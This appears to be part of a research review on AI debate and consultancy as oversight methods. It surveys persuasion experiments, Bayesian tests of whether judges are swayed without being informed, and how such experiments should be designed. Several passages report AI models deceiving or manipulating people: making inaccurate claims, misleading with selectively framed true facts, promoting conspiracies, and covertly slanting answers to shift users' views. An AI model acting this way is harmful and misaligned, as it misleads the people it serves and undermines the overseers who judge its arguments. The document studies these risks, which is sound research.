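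More persuasive conversations tended to contain more checkable claims, but those claims were less often accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

Inaccuracy may be a side effect of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

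In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the role of evidence by removing it. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against it under one of several sets of instructions.

| Condition | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
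| Conversation presented as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Participant told that the AI wants to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Replies half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last condition differed clearly from the standard conversation, and it removed about two-thirds of the effect. In a second study, belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation but by only 1.4 points among people who talked about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. The first study was too small to reliably detect differences of less than 6 or 7 points, so the instruction to persuade may still have had some effect. But if that instruction had caused most of the effect, telling the AI just to inform people should have weakened the result, and there was no sign of that.

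Experiments on elections suggest the same. Removing facts and evidence cut persuasion by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. In another experiment, described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), researchers kept the facts and claims the same and varied only the style of presentation. On average, people moved about 2.5 to 4 points toward the opposing argument.

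The study by Costello and colleagues doesn't show that debates about values work mainly by informing people. Its condition without facts also ruled out reasoning and counterargument, so it would have excluded the argument that people today have no right to impose burdens on people not yet born, even though that argument cites no evidence. The study also dealt with conspiracy theories, which are claims about what happened, so facts should matter more to them than to questions of fairness.

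People's stated views may also be a poor guide to their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a petition, but the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. How much people learned was closely tied to changes in attitude but not to changes in behavior. If the panel member's verdict commits her to something, such as speaking publicly in favor of the tax, a debate could influence that verdict in ways her credence doesn't reveal.

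### An advocate compared with a balanced source

*Just the Facts* had no neutral condition, since even the AI that only informed people gave them reasons to doubt their theory. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) come closer to comparing consultancy with a neutral briefing in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with an AI assistant that either presented a more positive view of social media or gave a balanced account of the pros and cons. People who talked to the positive assistant ended up 0.168 standard deviations more favorable to social media than the others. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101.

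The effect is modest, but the assistant was only slanting its answers. It shows that an AI that leans to one side without saying so can leave people with different opinions than a balanced one would, even after a single task. This side experiment had no group that talked about something else, so we can't tell how far the balanced account moved people.

In the main experiment, an assistant spent eight weeks secretly looking for natural opportunities to argue against people's views on a universal basic income. This shifted their views by only 0.034 standard deviations. One open conversation about the policy shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with a chat about autumn. The secret attempt had so little effect partly because the subject never came up with 40% of the people it targeted. That limitation wouldn't apply to a panel member who is already reading about the tax.

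How much an AI gets to write can matter as much as which side it is on. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against 56 elite human debaters, including four world champions. The humans chose the issues and had paid time to research them, yet the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the humans' 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since received coaching.

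This complicates comparisons between oversight methods. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the consultant had twice a debater's length limit, so it could make twice as many claims for its side. Format causes a similar problem for briefings. In the UK experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which is another reason to let judges question a briefing's writer.

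### How true claims can mislead

Even if a fact-checker removed the inaccurate claims from these conversations, the AI could still mislead people. Suppose a consultant arguing for the carbon tax says that a neighboring country's emissions fell by 15% in the five years after it introduced one. This is true, but emissions also fell by 14% in similar countries without the tax. The panel member will probably credit the tax with the whole 15%, although the consultant never said that it caused the whole drop.

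*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one that the evidence and context support, whether or not its individual statements are true. The choice, framing and order of true claims, which Holland and colleagues analyze in debates, can all mislead in this way. *JANUS* (2026) reviews older research on these techniques and on the use of impressively precise figures. Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression *paltering*.

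AI models can also mislead people with true claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested an AI instructed to promote conspiracy theories. When the AI also had to stick to true claims, it kept 64% of its usual effect. It emphasized suggestive facts, left out context and placed true statements side by side to imply something false, so checking each claim separately would have missed most of the problem. The restriction did help the truth, since an AI arguing against conspiracy theories was much more persuasive than one promoting them under the same rule.

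People aren't good at noticing even outright errors. In the contest with expert debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

The definition in *RCMN* works well for the neighboring country's emissions, because researchers can say what the evidence supports. It is much harder to apply to the values part of the question. A consultant who talks at length about flooded towns and briefly about fuel bills encourages the panel member to give more weight to future generations. Researchers could call that misleading only if they knew how much weight she ought to give them.

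In election experiments, the same method moved voters in opposite directions, so the direction of a shift reveals little about which side has the better case. Researchers told chatbots to support either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points toward Harris, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points.

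The Spokesman-Review reported that chatbots supporting right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Researchers comparing debates on the carbon tax could check for a similar imbalance by counting each side's errors, even without knowing which position is right. The side with more errors might still have the better position, but a shift in opinion toward it would deserve more suspicion.

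### Two persuasive AIs on opposite sides

Nearly all of these experiments used a single AI with no opponent. The table shows which conditions the main experiments included.

| Experiment | Judges | Opposed AIs | One advocate | Balanced AI | No arguments, or unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, moral dilemmas | AI | yes | yes | no | no |
| Hewitt and colleagues, policy proposals | people | no | no | yes | yes |
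| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK political issues | people | no | yes | no | yes |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | people | no | yes | yes | no |
| Velez and colleagues, basic income | people | no | yes | no | yes |

One might expect two equally persuasive AIs to cancel each other out, but their effects need not simply add up. In the invented figures used earlier, the panel member's unaided credence in the tax is 40%. It rises to 70% after a consultant argues for the tax and stays at 40% after a consultant argues against it. If the two effects added up, reading both cases would leave her at 70%. Instead she ends at 52%. The difference is what statisticians call an interaction:

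both − for − against + unaided = 52 − 70 − 40 + 40 = −18 points

The case against the tax had no effect when presented alone, perhaps because she already agreed with it, but it took away 18 points when presented alongside the case for the tax. Experiments with one advocate at a time could not have shown this.

An opponent should help most when the other side leaves something out. The debater opposing the tax would benefit from mentioning that emissions also fell in countries without one. It could also point out invented figures, which listeners rarely notice on their own. Rahman and colleagues found that the debaters in their COVID-19 experiment relied mostly on evidence, so having an opponent doesn't necessarily push an AI toward emotional appeals.

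The persuasion experiments give a reason for doubt, however. If listeners respond to the number of claims and not to their accuracy, a debater may gain more by adding claims of its own than by correcting its opponent's. For the most persuasive combination of settings in the UK experiments, the researchers estimated about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. An opponent would have to deal with six or seven errors, and a correction usually takes more words than the original claim. With equal word limits, the opponent could easily run out of room for its own case. But exposing one error might make the judge distrust everything else the debater says, in which case a single correction would be enough. We can't tell which would happen from experiments with an unopposed advocate.

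The nearest test with human participants is *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), though it studied everyday persuasion, not policy or moral questions. Japanese participants watched and joined a conversation in which one AI encouraged them to do something and a second AI argued back. They changed their attitudes less when the second AI stayed unconvinced. They may have been influenced by its reaction as well as its arguments. This is a concern for debate because the rules often forbid debaters to concede, as Carro and colleagues' instructions did. A debater that has to go on disagreeing could make a judge less likely to accept the better answer just by never appearing persuaded.

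No study has tested whether people reach different verdicts on a policy after an AI debate than after a balanced AI briefing containing the same facts. Nobody appears to have scored AI debates against deliberative polls, or removed the evidence from a debate about values to find out how much the moral arguments alone persuade people. It is also unknown how long a debate's effects on such questions last. Among people surveyed again five to ten months after the contest between AI and expert debaters, only 1.9 of the AI's original 12.9 points of persuasion remained. If the effects of a policy debate fade as quickly, a panel that votes on the carbon tax the same afternoon could adopt a policy that most of its members no longer support by the time it takes effect.

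## Can changes in belief reveal persuasion without information?

Changes in belief can reveal persuasion without information when researchers look at many questions. A rational judge can't predict which way new arguments will move her, so a predictable drift in judges' credences is a sign of error, and researchers can measure the drift without an answer key. In assigned consultancy, a drift toward the consultant's side means that judges give the consultant's arguments too much weight. A lack of drift is much weaker evidence that judges are doing well, since judges who ignore everything they hear don't drift either.

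### Why expected changes must cancel

Ideally, researchers would compare how far an argument moved a judge with how far it should have moved her. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), on AI models that give in to their users, points out that Bayes' rule would give the correct shift if we knew the initial confidence and exactly how informative the source was. In ordinary conversation we usually know neither.

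The average change is easier to pin down. Suppose a panel member gives the carbon tax a credence of 40% and is certain that tomorrow's debate will leave her at 60%. She then already has reason to believe what the debate will tell her, so she should be at 60% today. She can expect to change her mind, but the possible moves up and down, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel:

expected later credence = present credence

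Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a set of possible later credences "Bayes plausible" if its average equals the present credence. They prove that rationality imposes no other restriction, because any such set could come from a rational judge who received some kind of evidence.

### The coin-toss test

In assigned consultancy, a coin toss picks the consultant's side, so the choice of side carries no information about the right answer. On average over many questions, the judge's credence in that side should therefore be the same afterwards as it was beforehand. Because the coin gives the consultant each answer half the time, the average credence in the consultant's side starts at 50% whatever the judges believe, and it should also end at 50%.

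In the invented figures used earlier, the panel member's credence in "yes" is 40% at first, 70% after a consultant argues for the tax and 40% after one argues against it. Her final credence in the consultant's side is therefore 70% or 60%, an average of 65%. On a single question this isn't evidence of a mistake, because there may be unusually good arguments on both sides. If judges averaged 65% over hundreds of questions, they would be trusting consultants too much.

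The test is closely related to the assigned-side effect. Let *c*₊ be the average credence in an answer when the consultant argues for it and *c*₋ the average when the consultant argues against it. Then

average credence in the consultant's side = ½ + ½(*c*₊ − *c*₋)

So for rational judges, the assigned-side effect on credences should average zero over many questions, though the effect on verdicts can still be large.

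To see why, suppose judges start every question at 50%. Consultants always find a good argument for a true answer, and find one for 60% of false answers. A judge who hears a good argument should then have a credence in the consultant's side of

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

A bad argument lowers her credence to zero, since true answers never produce one. Consultants have a good argument 80% of the time, and her credence after hearing one is 62.5%, so her average credence is 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. But she chooses whichever answer she finds more probable, so her verdict follows the consultant 80% of the time. The assigned-side effect on her verdicts is therefore 60 points, even though her reasoning is perfect.

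For the same reason, the 73% following rate that Rahman and colleagues found doesn't show that their judges were gullible. AI judges in the same study did better when the consultant argued for the right answer and much worse when it argued for the wrong one. That doesn't show gullibility either, because even the perfect judge in the example is right every time when the consultant is right but only 40% of the time when the consultant is wrong.

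The next table compares her with judges who are wrong about how often a false answer has a good argument. The true figure is 60% in every row.

| What the judge believes the figure to be | Credence after a good argument | Average credence in the consultant's side | Verdicts for the consultant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 62% | 80% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 53% | 42% | 80% |

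All three judges give the same verdicts and are right 70% of the time. Only their credences show that the first is too trusting and the third too suspicious. On contested questions of value, a capable consultant can probably make a good case for almost any side, so a judge who knows this should barely change their credence after hearing only one such case.

*BASIL* (2025) tests AI models without an answer key in a different way. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate a credence from a model's own probability estimates, then compares the result with the credence the model reports. This can expose a mistake in a single judgment, but the trusting judge in the first row would pass because her 77% follows correctly from her mistaken belief about false answers.

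### What the coin-toss test requires

Judges have to know that a coin toss decided which side the consultant argues. If they think the consultant chose its side and is usually right, they should move toward that side, and the change in their beliefs shows only that nobody told them how the experiment worked.

The judges' initial credences also have to be calibrated, meaning that answers they consider 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. If these answers were right only half the time, the average credence in the consultant's side in the example above would end about 3 points below 50%, even if the judges knew exactly how often false answers have good arguments. If the judges gave 60% to answers that are right 90% of the time, it would end about 1 point above 50%. Nobody can check whether credences about what people owe future generations are calibrated. The test is safest on questions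 where judges start near 50%, because the coin toss then guarantees that the consultant's side is right as often as the judges think.

The short-story experiment by Michael and colleagues comes close to meeting these requirements. Most judges began near 50%, and they reported a credence on every turn. The published comparison of honest and dishonest consultants uses verdicts, but the team also released its data, so someone could probably run the test on the credences.

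The test doesn't work for open consultancy because the AI's choice of side can carry information. If the AI picks the right answer 80% of the time, a judge who knows this should end with an average credence of 80% in the side it picks. Checking whether 80% is correct requires an answer key.

Having the judge disregard the AI's choice of side doesn't help. Roger recommended this in *Open consultancy* for judges in training, because a judge who came to trust the AI completely would give it nothing more to learn from. But an AI that usually chooses the right side will have good arguments more often than one assigned a side by coin toss. With the figures from the example, a judge who treated the choice as a coin toss would still have an average belief of 57.5% in the AI's side, without misjudging its arguments.

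The coin-toss test can also detect the advantage of speaking last that Carro and colleagues found in debates. If a coin toss decides who speaks last, judges' average credence in the last speaker's answer should stay at 50%.

### Changing one's mind without becoming more certain

Another test uses the credences a judge reports during a debate. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much people change their minds with how much more certain they become. They measure movement by squaring each change in credence and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational judge,

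expected movement = expected reduction in *p*(1 − *p*)

This follows from the martingale property. If a credence goes from *p* to *p*′ in one step, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

The average of *p*′ is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Suppose the panel member reports these credences during a debate on the carbon tax.

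| Stage | Credence in "yes" | Squared change | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 40% | | 0.24 |
| After the opening speeches | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| After the first rebuttals | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| After the last rebuttals | 60% | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Her movement is 0.14, but she is exactly as uncertain at the end as at the start. She may have let each speaker sway her in turn, or she may have weighed a series of good arguments that happened to conflict. The equation applies to the average over everything she might have heard, and a perfectly rational judge will often move more or less than that average.

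Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and reports the probability that both will be heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, her estimate drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which matches her initial uncertainty as it should, but no single path has that value.

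A single path would have to be extreme to count as evidence against rational updating. They prove that a rational person who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07. The panel member would need about nine swings of 50 points to reach that. Too little movement in a single path is never good evidence, because rational people sometimes become confident in many tiny steps. For example, a voter may grow slightly surer that a politician with a narrow lead will win after each day of the campaign without a gaffe. For a test that combines many paths, their rule of thumb is a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 22 debates like this one.

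Augenblick and Rabin studied forecasts by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that beliefs moved about 20% more than uncertainty fell. Beliefs can move too much because people overreact to new information or forget what they knew before. They can move too little because people underreact or because of confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

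Careless reporting also looks like excess movement. If each reported credence contains an independent random error with variance σ², each step adds 2σ² to the expected movement. Typical errors of 10 percentage points would add 0.06 over three steps, a large part of the panel member's 0.14.

The test doesn't work when a judge starts at 50%. If *p* is one half, 2*p* − 1 is zero, so movement equals the reduction in uncertainty whatever credence the judge moves to. On questions about a hidden story, where the coin-toss test works best, nearly everyone starts at 50%, so researchers would learn almost nothing from comparing credences before and after the debate.

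### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a different predictable pattern, which they call belief entrenchment. This is a tendency to become surer of whatever one already believes. They fitted the regression

change in credence = *M* × earlier credence + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a rational judge with calibrated credences. If the score is 0.1, a credence that starts at 80% will on average gain 5 percentage points more in the next step than one that starts at 30%. A negative score means that credences tend to move back from the extremes.

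The team tested six AI models on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from prediction sites, considered opinions from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post strongly held views and invite counterarguments, and decided whether a conference should accept research papers. Each model reasoned step by step on its own in one condition and debated a copy of itself in the other. Another AI model, usually GPT-4o, read the text and estimated the probability of "yes" after each step. The team also varied the instructions, sometimes asking for critical thinking and sometimes for arguments that supported the model's existing belief. This gave 18 combinations of model and instructions for each kind of question.

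| Questions | Average score, reasoning alone | Average score, debate | Clearly positive, reasoning alone | Clearly positive, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | −0.01 | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| ChangeMyView opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.06 | 0.14 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

He and colleagues conclude from a regression on all the results that debate reduces entrenchment. The averages support this for forecasts and, less strongly, for opinions, but debates about papers had higher entrenchment scores than solitary reasoning. Few debates about opinions had clearly positive scores, but this is only weak evidence that debate helped. The scores for debate were less precise, so even an estimate of 0.09 could fall short of statistical significance, whereas 0.02 was enough for some models reasoning alone.

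When models reasoned alone, entrenchment was worse on opinions than on forecasts for every model and every set of instructions. The difference may be partly due to how the team measured credences. The model that estimated them received all the steps at once and was told to use only the steps up to each point. If a strong ending for "yes" still raised its estimate for the beginning, the first credence would predict later changes even without entrenchment.

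Overly cautious first credences would have the same effect. Suppose a model's first credence is 60% when the considerations it already has justify 80%, and 40% when they justify 20%. As it reasons further, its credences will spread out toward those values, and it will get a positive score for improving.

He and colleagues could check whether this was happening with forecasts, because the events had since been decided. Combinations with scores further from zero made worse forecasts. Models reasoning alone did slightly better than always answering 50% when their score was near zero, and worse than that when it was near 0.04. If the high scores came from useful corrections to cautious first guesses, those combinations should have forecast better. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish a link between score and accuracy for paper acceptance, perhaps because the conference's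 decisions are unreliable. The opinions could not be checked against outcomes, so applying the result to them assumes that a positive score means the same thing for opinions as for forecasts.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite pattern when AI models chose a series of laboratory experiments. The models overreacted to new data on both the Martingale Score and the movement test. The team also showed that random errors in measuring credences push the Martingale Score down. If true credences have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, a rational judge would score about −0.06, which is as large as many of the scores in the table. The team's corrections brought a simulated rational agent's results back to about zero. Without such corrections, small negative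 scores for debate may reflect only noise.

An AI model's credences can drift even when it receives no arguments. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. An AI judge that reports a credence after every speech might drift for the same reason, so researchers should also ask it repeatedly without showing it a debate.

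### Passing the tests without learning anything

A panel member who stops listening and reports 40% throughout passes every test described here. Her average credence doesn't drift, her movement and reduction in uncertainty are both zero, and her first credence doesn't predict any change. Augenblick and Rabin point out that ignoring a signal is consistent with their equation because a rational person who never received it would report the same credences.

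Judges can also pass these tests when their beliefs move a great deal for bad reasons. Suppose they start with 50% credence in the consultant's side, then go to 90% when the consultant sounds confident and to 10% when it sounds hesitant. If each happens half the time regardless of which side is right, their average credence is still 50%. The movement test can't detect a problem in a single step from 50%, and the Martingale Score only works when initial credences differ. With an answer key, researchers would see that these judges are right half the time and 90% confident.

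Opposite mistakes can also cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A panel member might give too much weight to an anecdote about a flooded town and too little to the text of a bill, and still average 50%. Researchers would have to analyze weak and strong arguments separately to detect these errors.

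Even a faultless judge may gain little from what she hears. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and has to report the full result of his investigation to a court. But he can choose what to investigate, so he designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the judge's credence in guilt rises to 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. Otherwise it falls to zero. She convicts 60% of defendants, although her average credence is still 30% and she knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

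Without any evidence, the judge would have acquitted everyone and been right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's evidence, she is still right 70% of the time, because half of the people she convicts are innocent. An AI debater that could similarly choose which true facts to look up could change many verdicts without causing drift or making the judge more accurate.

### What the judge is uncertain about

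All these tests treat a credence as the probability that something is true. Michael and colleagues note that judges in the short-story experiment were in effect estimating which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They add that when an AI system answers real users, ambiguous questions have to be resolved according to the judge's own situation, values and goals. The panel member has no marked answer to guess, so it is less clear what her 60% is a probability of.

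He et al. asked for the probability that "yes" was the correct answer, even for opinions from ChangeMyView. Someone who believes in moral facts can take that question literally. Kim et al. avoid the issue by testing only whether a model's successive probabilities are consistent with each other, since ordinary questions may have no true probabilities to compare them with. A judge who passes such a test is coherent but could still be cruel.

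The panel member could also treat her credence as a prediction of what she would conclude if she were well informed, the standard Irving and Askell proposed. The martingale property then applies, since her prediction should already reflect any change she can foresee. But if Sugden is right that people have no settled conclusion to uncover, there may be nothing definite for her to predict. A debate could also change the values on which she would base that conclusion.

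Or her 60% may express how strongly she supports the tax. In that case the martingale property doesn't apply, because people can rationally foresee changes in what they care about. She might know that meeting families from a flooded town will make her care more about the climate, yet have no reason to care more today. A predictable rise in her support after such a meeting wouldn't be a mistake in reasoning.

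The coin-toss test remains useful even on that reading. If panel members' support consistently moves toward whichever side the consultant happens to defend, a coin toss partly determines what they end up wanting. They could reasonably object to that without settling what their credences mean.

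## How should an experiment with all the conditions be designed and read?

An experiment could give judges in every condition the same questions, with each condition adding one element to the previous one. Even without an answer key, this would show which elements change people's verdicts. To do that reliably, the experiment would need several hundred judgments per condition, spread over dozens of questions. It would also need a measure besides the verdicts, such as a test of relevant knowledge, to help tell whether a debate informed the judges or only swayed them.

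### Adding one ingredient at a time

| Condition | What the judge gets | What this step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | The question alone | |
| Placebo | A conversation with an AI about garden birds | Time and attention |
| Neutral briefing | The considerations on each side | Information |
| Assigned consultancy | One AI arguing for a side chosen by coin toss | Advocacy |
| Double consultancy | Separate cases for both sides | The other side |
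| Debate | Cases for both sides, with replies | Rebuttal |

Researchers should report the consultancy results separately for each side, because consultants can sway judges strongly in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Moving from a briefing to consultancy gives the judge an advocate but also removes the considerations on the other side. Comparing the briefing directly with double consultancy avoids this problem.

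The five steps add up to the total difference between unaided judgment and debate by arithmetic, so their sum doesn't show that each ingredient has a fixed effect. For example, rebuttals may greatly help a panel member who has read two partisan cases about the carbon tax, but not one who already knows from a briefing that a second bill returns the money to households.

The judge's instructions can change the gap between conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reran one pair of models after deleting instructions that told the judge to distrust the AI's defense of its own answer. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7, because consultancy's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while debate's barely moved.

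To find out whether debate still helps people who have read a briefing, researchers have to include a condition with both. An interaction combines four uncertain shares instead of two, so detecting one takes twice as many judges per condition as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

### What to hold equal

The same AI model should write the briefing, the one-sided cases and the debate speeches, using the same bill and research papers. If the model also proposes the answer, researchers should generate it once and reuse it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did this, so differences between its conditions couldn't come from the model happening to solve a problem better in one of them.

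Length is harder to match. If judges read 600 words in every condition, a single consultant has 600 words for its side and each debater has only 300. If every advocate gets 300 words, judges in consultancy read half as much as judges of a debate. Researchers can run consultancy at both lengths to see whether this matters. It did in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI lost its lead over coached human debaters when limited to human speed and message length. Even then, conversations with the AI averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for those with the humans.

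Judges also need the same amount of time and the same chance to ask questions in every condition. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people could question the consultant but could only read the debate, which the AIs had written beforehand. Part of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from conversation rather than from an opponent's presence.

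Every judge should know how the AI came to argue for its side, because the coin-toss test of credences depends on that knowledge. The word "neutral" at the top of a briefing invites trust, so researchers could remove it for some judges to measure how much of the briefing's effect comes from the label. In debates, both AIs should write at the same time or take turns going second, since Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker tends to win.

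### Random assignment and a registered prediction

A computer should assign judges to conditions at random, with every question appearing equally often in each condition. Dropping people afterwards can undo the randomization. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. Failing an attention check after the debate or consultancy was one reason for exclusion. If more people lose attention while reading a debate than while chatting with a consultant, those who remain in the debate group will be more patient on average. Researchers can avoid this by checking attention before assigning anyone to a condition.

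Asking for a verdict both before and after the session makes the comparison more precise. Many survey researchers now treat asking twice as harmless, but *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that the main study behind that view rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practiced survey-takers. A random half of each group could skip the first question to show whether answering it changes the result.

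The researchers should also register their prediction before they collect data. Six conditions allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant even if no condition has an effect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations of AI models, corrects for all the comparisons, including those a researcher doesn't report. Naming the five steps as the main tests would reduce the number of comparisons. The registration should also state what each explanation predicts. For example, if debate works by informing people, judges who read a debate should know more about the tax afterwards than judges who talked about birds.

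### How many judges

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of judges who answer "yes" in two conditions. The number of independent judgments needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Researchers need about 390 judgments per condition, or 2,340 for all six, to tell 45% from 55%. They need about 1,560 per condition to detect a 5-point difference near 50%. If they test all five steps and lower the significance level to 1% to compensate, they need about 580 per condition to detect a 10-point difference.

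Few debate experiments with human judges have been this large. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* aimed for at least 200 people across ten cells, assuming a medium-sized effect. It had 80 people in consultancy and 92 in debate. By the formula above, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences in final accuracy of about 21 points or more, and the observed difference was 9 points.

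When researchers find no difference, they should report how large a difference they could have missed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports 80% power to detect gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points for the two pairs of models where it found no gain from debate. It therefore claims only that debate brought these pairs no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points.

All these figures assume that the judgments are independent. A panel member who dislikes taxes will tend to say "no" to several tax questions, so her second verdict adds less information than a verdict from someone new. If each judge gives *m* verdicts in one condition, and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number grows by a factor of

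1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Medical researchers use the same correction for people who share a workplace. In *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, a trial in Yemen, the planners expected 16 nurses per hospital and a correlation of 0.05 within each hospital, which raised the number of nurses needed in each group from 93 to 163. The judges in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues completed an average of 8.8 debates each. If the correlation between one person's verdicts was 0.1, their 448 debates gave only about as much information as 250 debates each judged by a different person.

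Researchers could instead give each judge different questions in different conditions, so that her general leanings largely cancel out. But after reading a debate, she may start looking for the side missing from her next consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave each person a single session to prevent this, though that design costs more.

### How many questions

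If all 390 judges in each condition consider the carbon tax, the experiment shows how debate affects verdicts on the carbon tax. That may be all an advisory panel wants to know. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about policy questions in general have to allow for debate having different effects on different questions. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of its true effect across questions and *Q* the number of questions. With shares near 50% and *n* judgments per condition, the variance of the estimated average effect is roughly

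*τ*²/*Q* + 1/(2*n*)

More judges reduce only the second term. Suppose *τ* is 15 points and the true average effect is 10 points. With ten questions, the chance of detecting the effect can't exceed about 56%, however many judges take part. With 40 questions, about 700 judgments per condition give an 80% chance of detecting it.

*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* makes the same point about psychology experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items: power typically doesn't approach 100% as the number of people grows. According to *Power contours* (2019), the limit on power depends on how many items there are and how much they vary. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) criticized psychologists for seldom taking the sampling of items into account in their analyses, despite numerous warnings. In *The Limits of Single-Topic Experiments*,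 Clifford and Rainey (2023) estimate that in a representative case, the confidence interval from a study of one topic might be only half as wide as it should be for conclusions about topics in general.

Experiments with AI judges have the same problem. A researcher who runs one AI judge a thousand times on the carbon tax has a thousand verdicts from one judge on one question, and *evalci* warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. Related questions, such as several about the same bill, also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reanalyzed AI test results, allowing for related questions, and found that standard errors could be more than three times as large as the usual calculation gives.

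*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that even the corrected standard errors tend to be too small when the questions fall into only a few groups. Designers of medical trials commonly estimate the correlation within groups from a pilot study, and researchers planning a debate experiment could do the same before deciding how many questions to write.

### One result and three readings

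As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers ask 390 judges in each condition whether the government should introduce a carbon tax. Each judge answers once. In consultancy, half the judges hear the case for the tax and the other half hear the case against it.

| Condition | "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 50% |
| Neutral briefing | 58% |
| Consultant arguing for the tax | 75% |
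| Consultant arguing against the tax | 35% |
| Debate | 57% |

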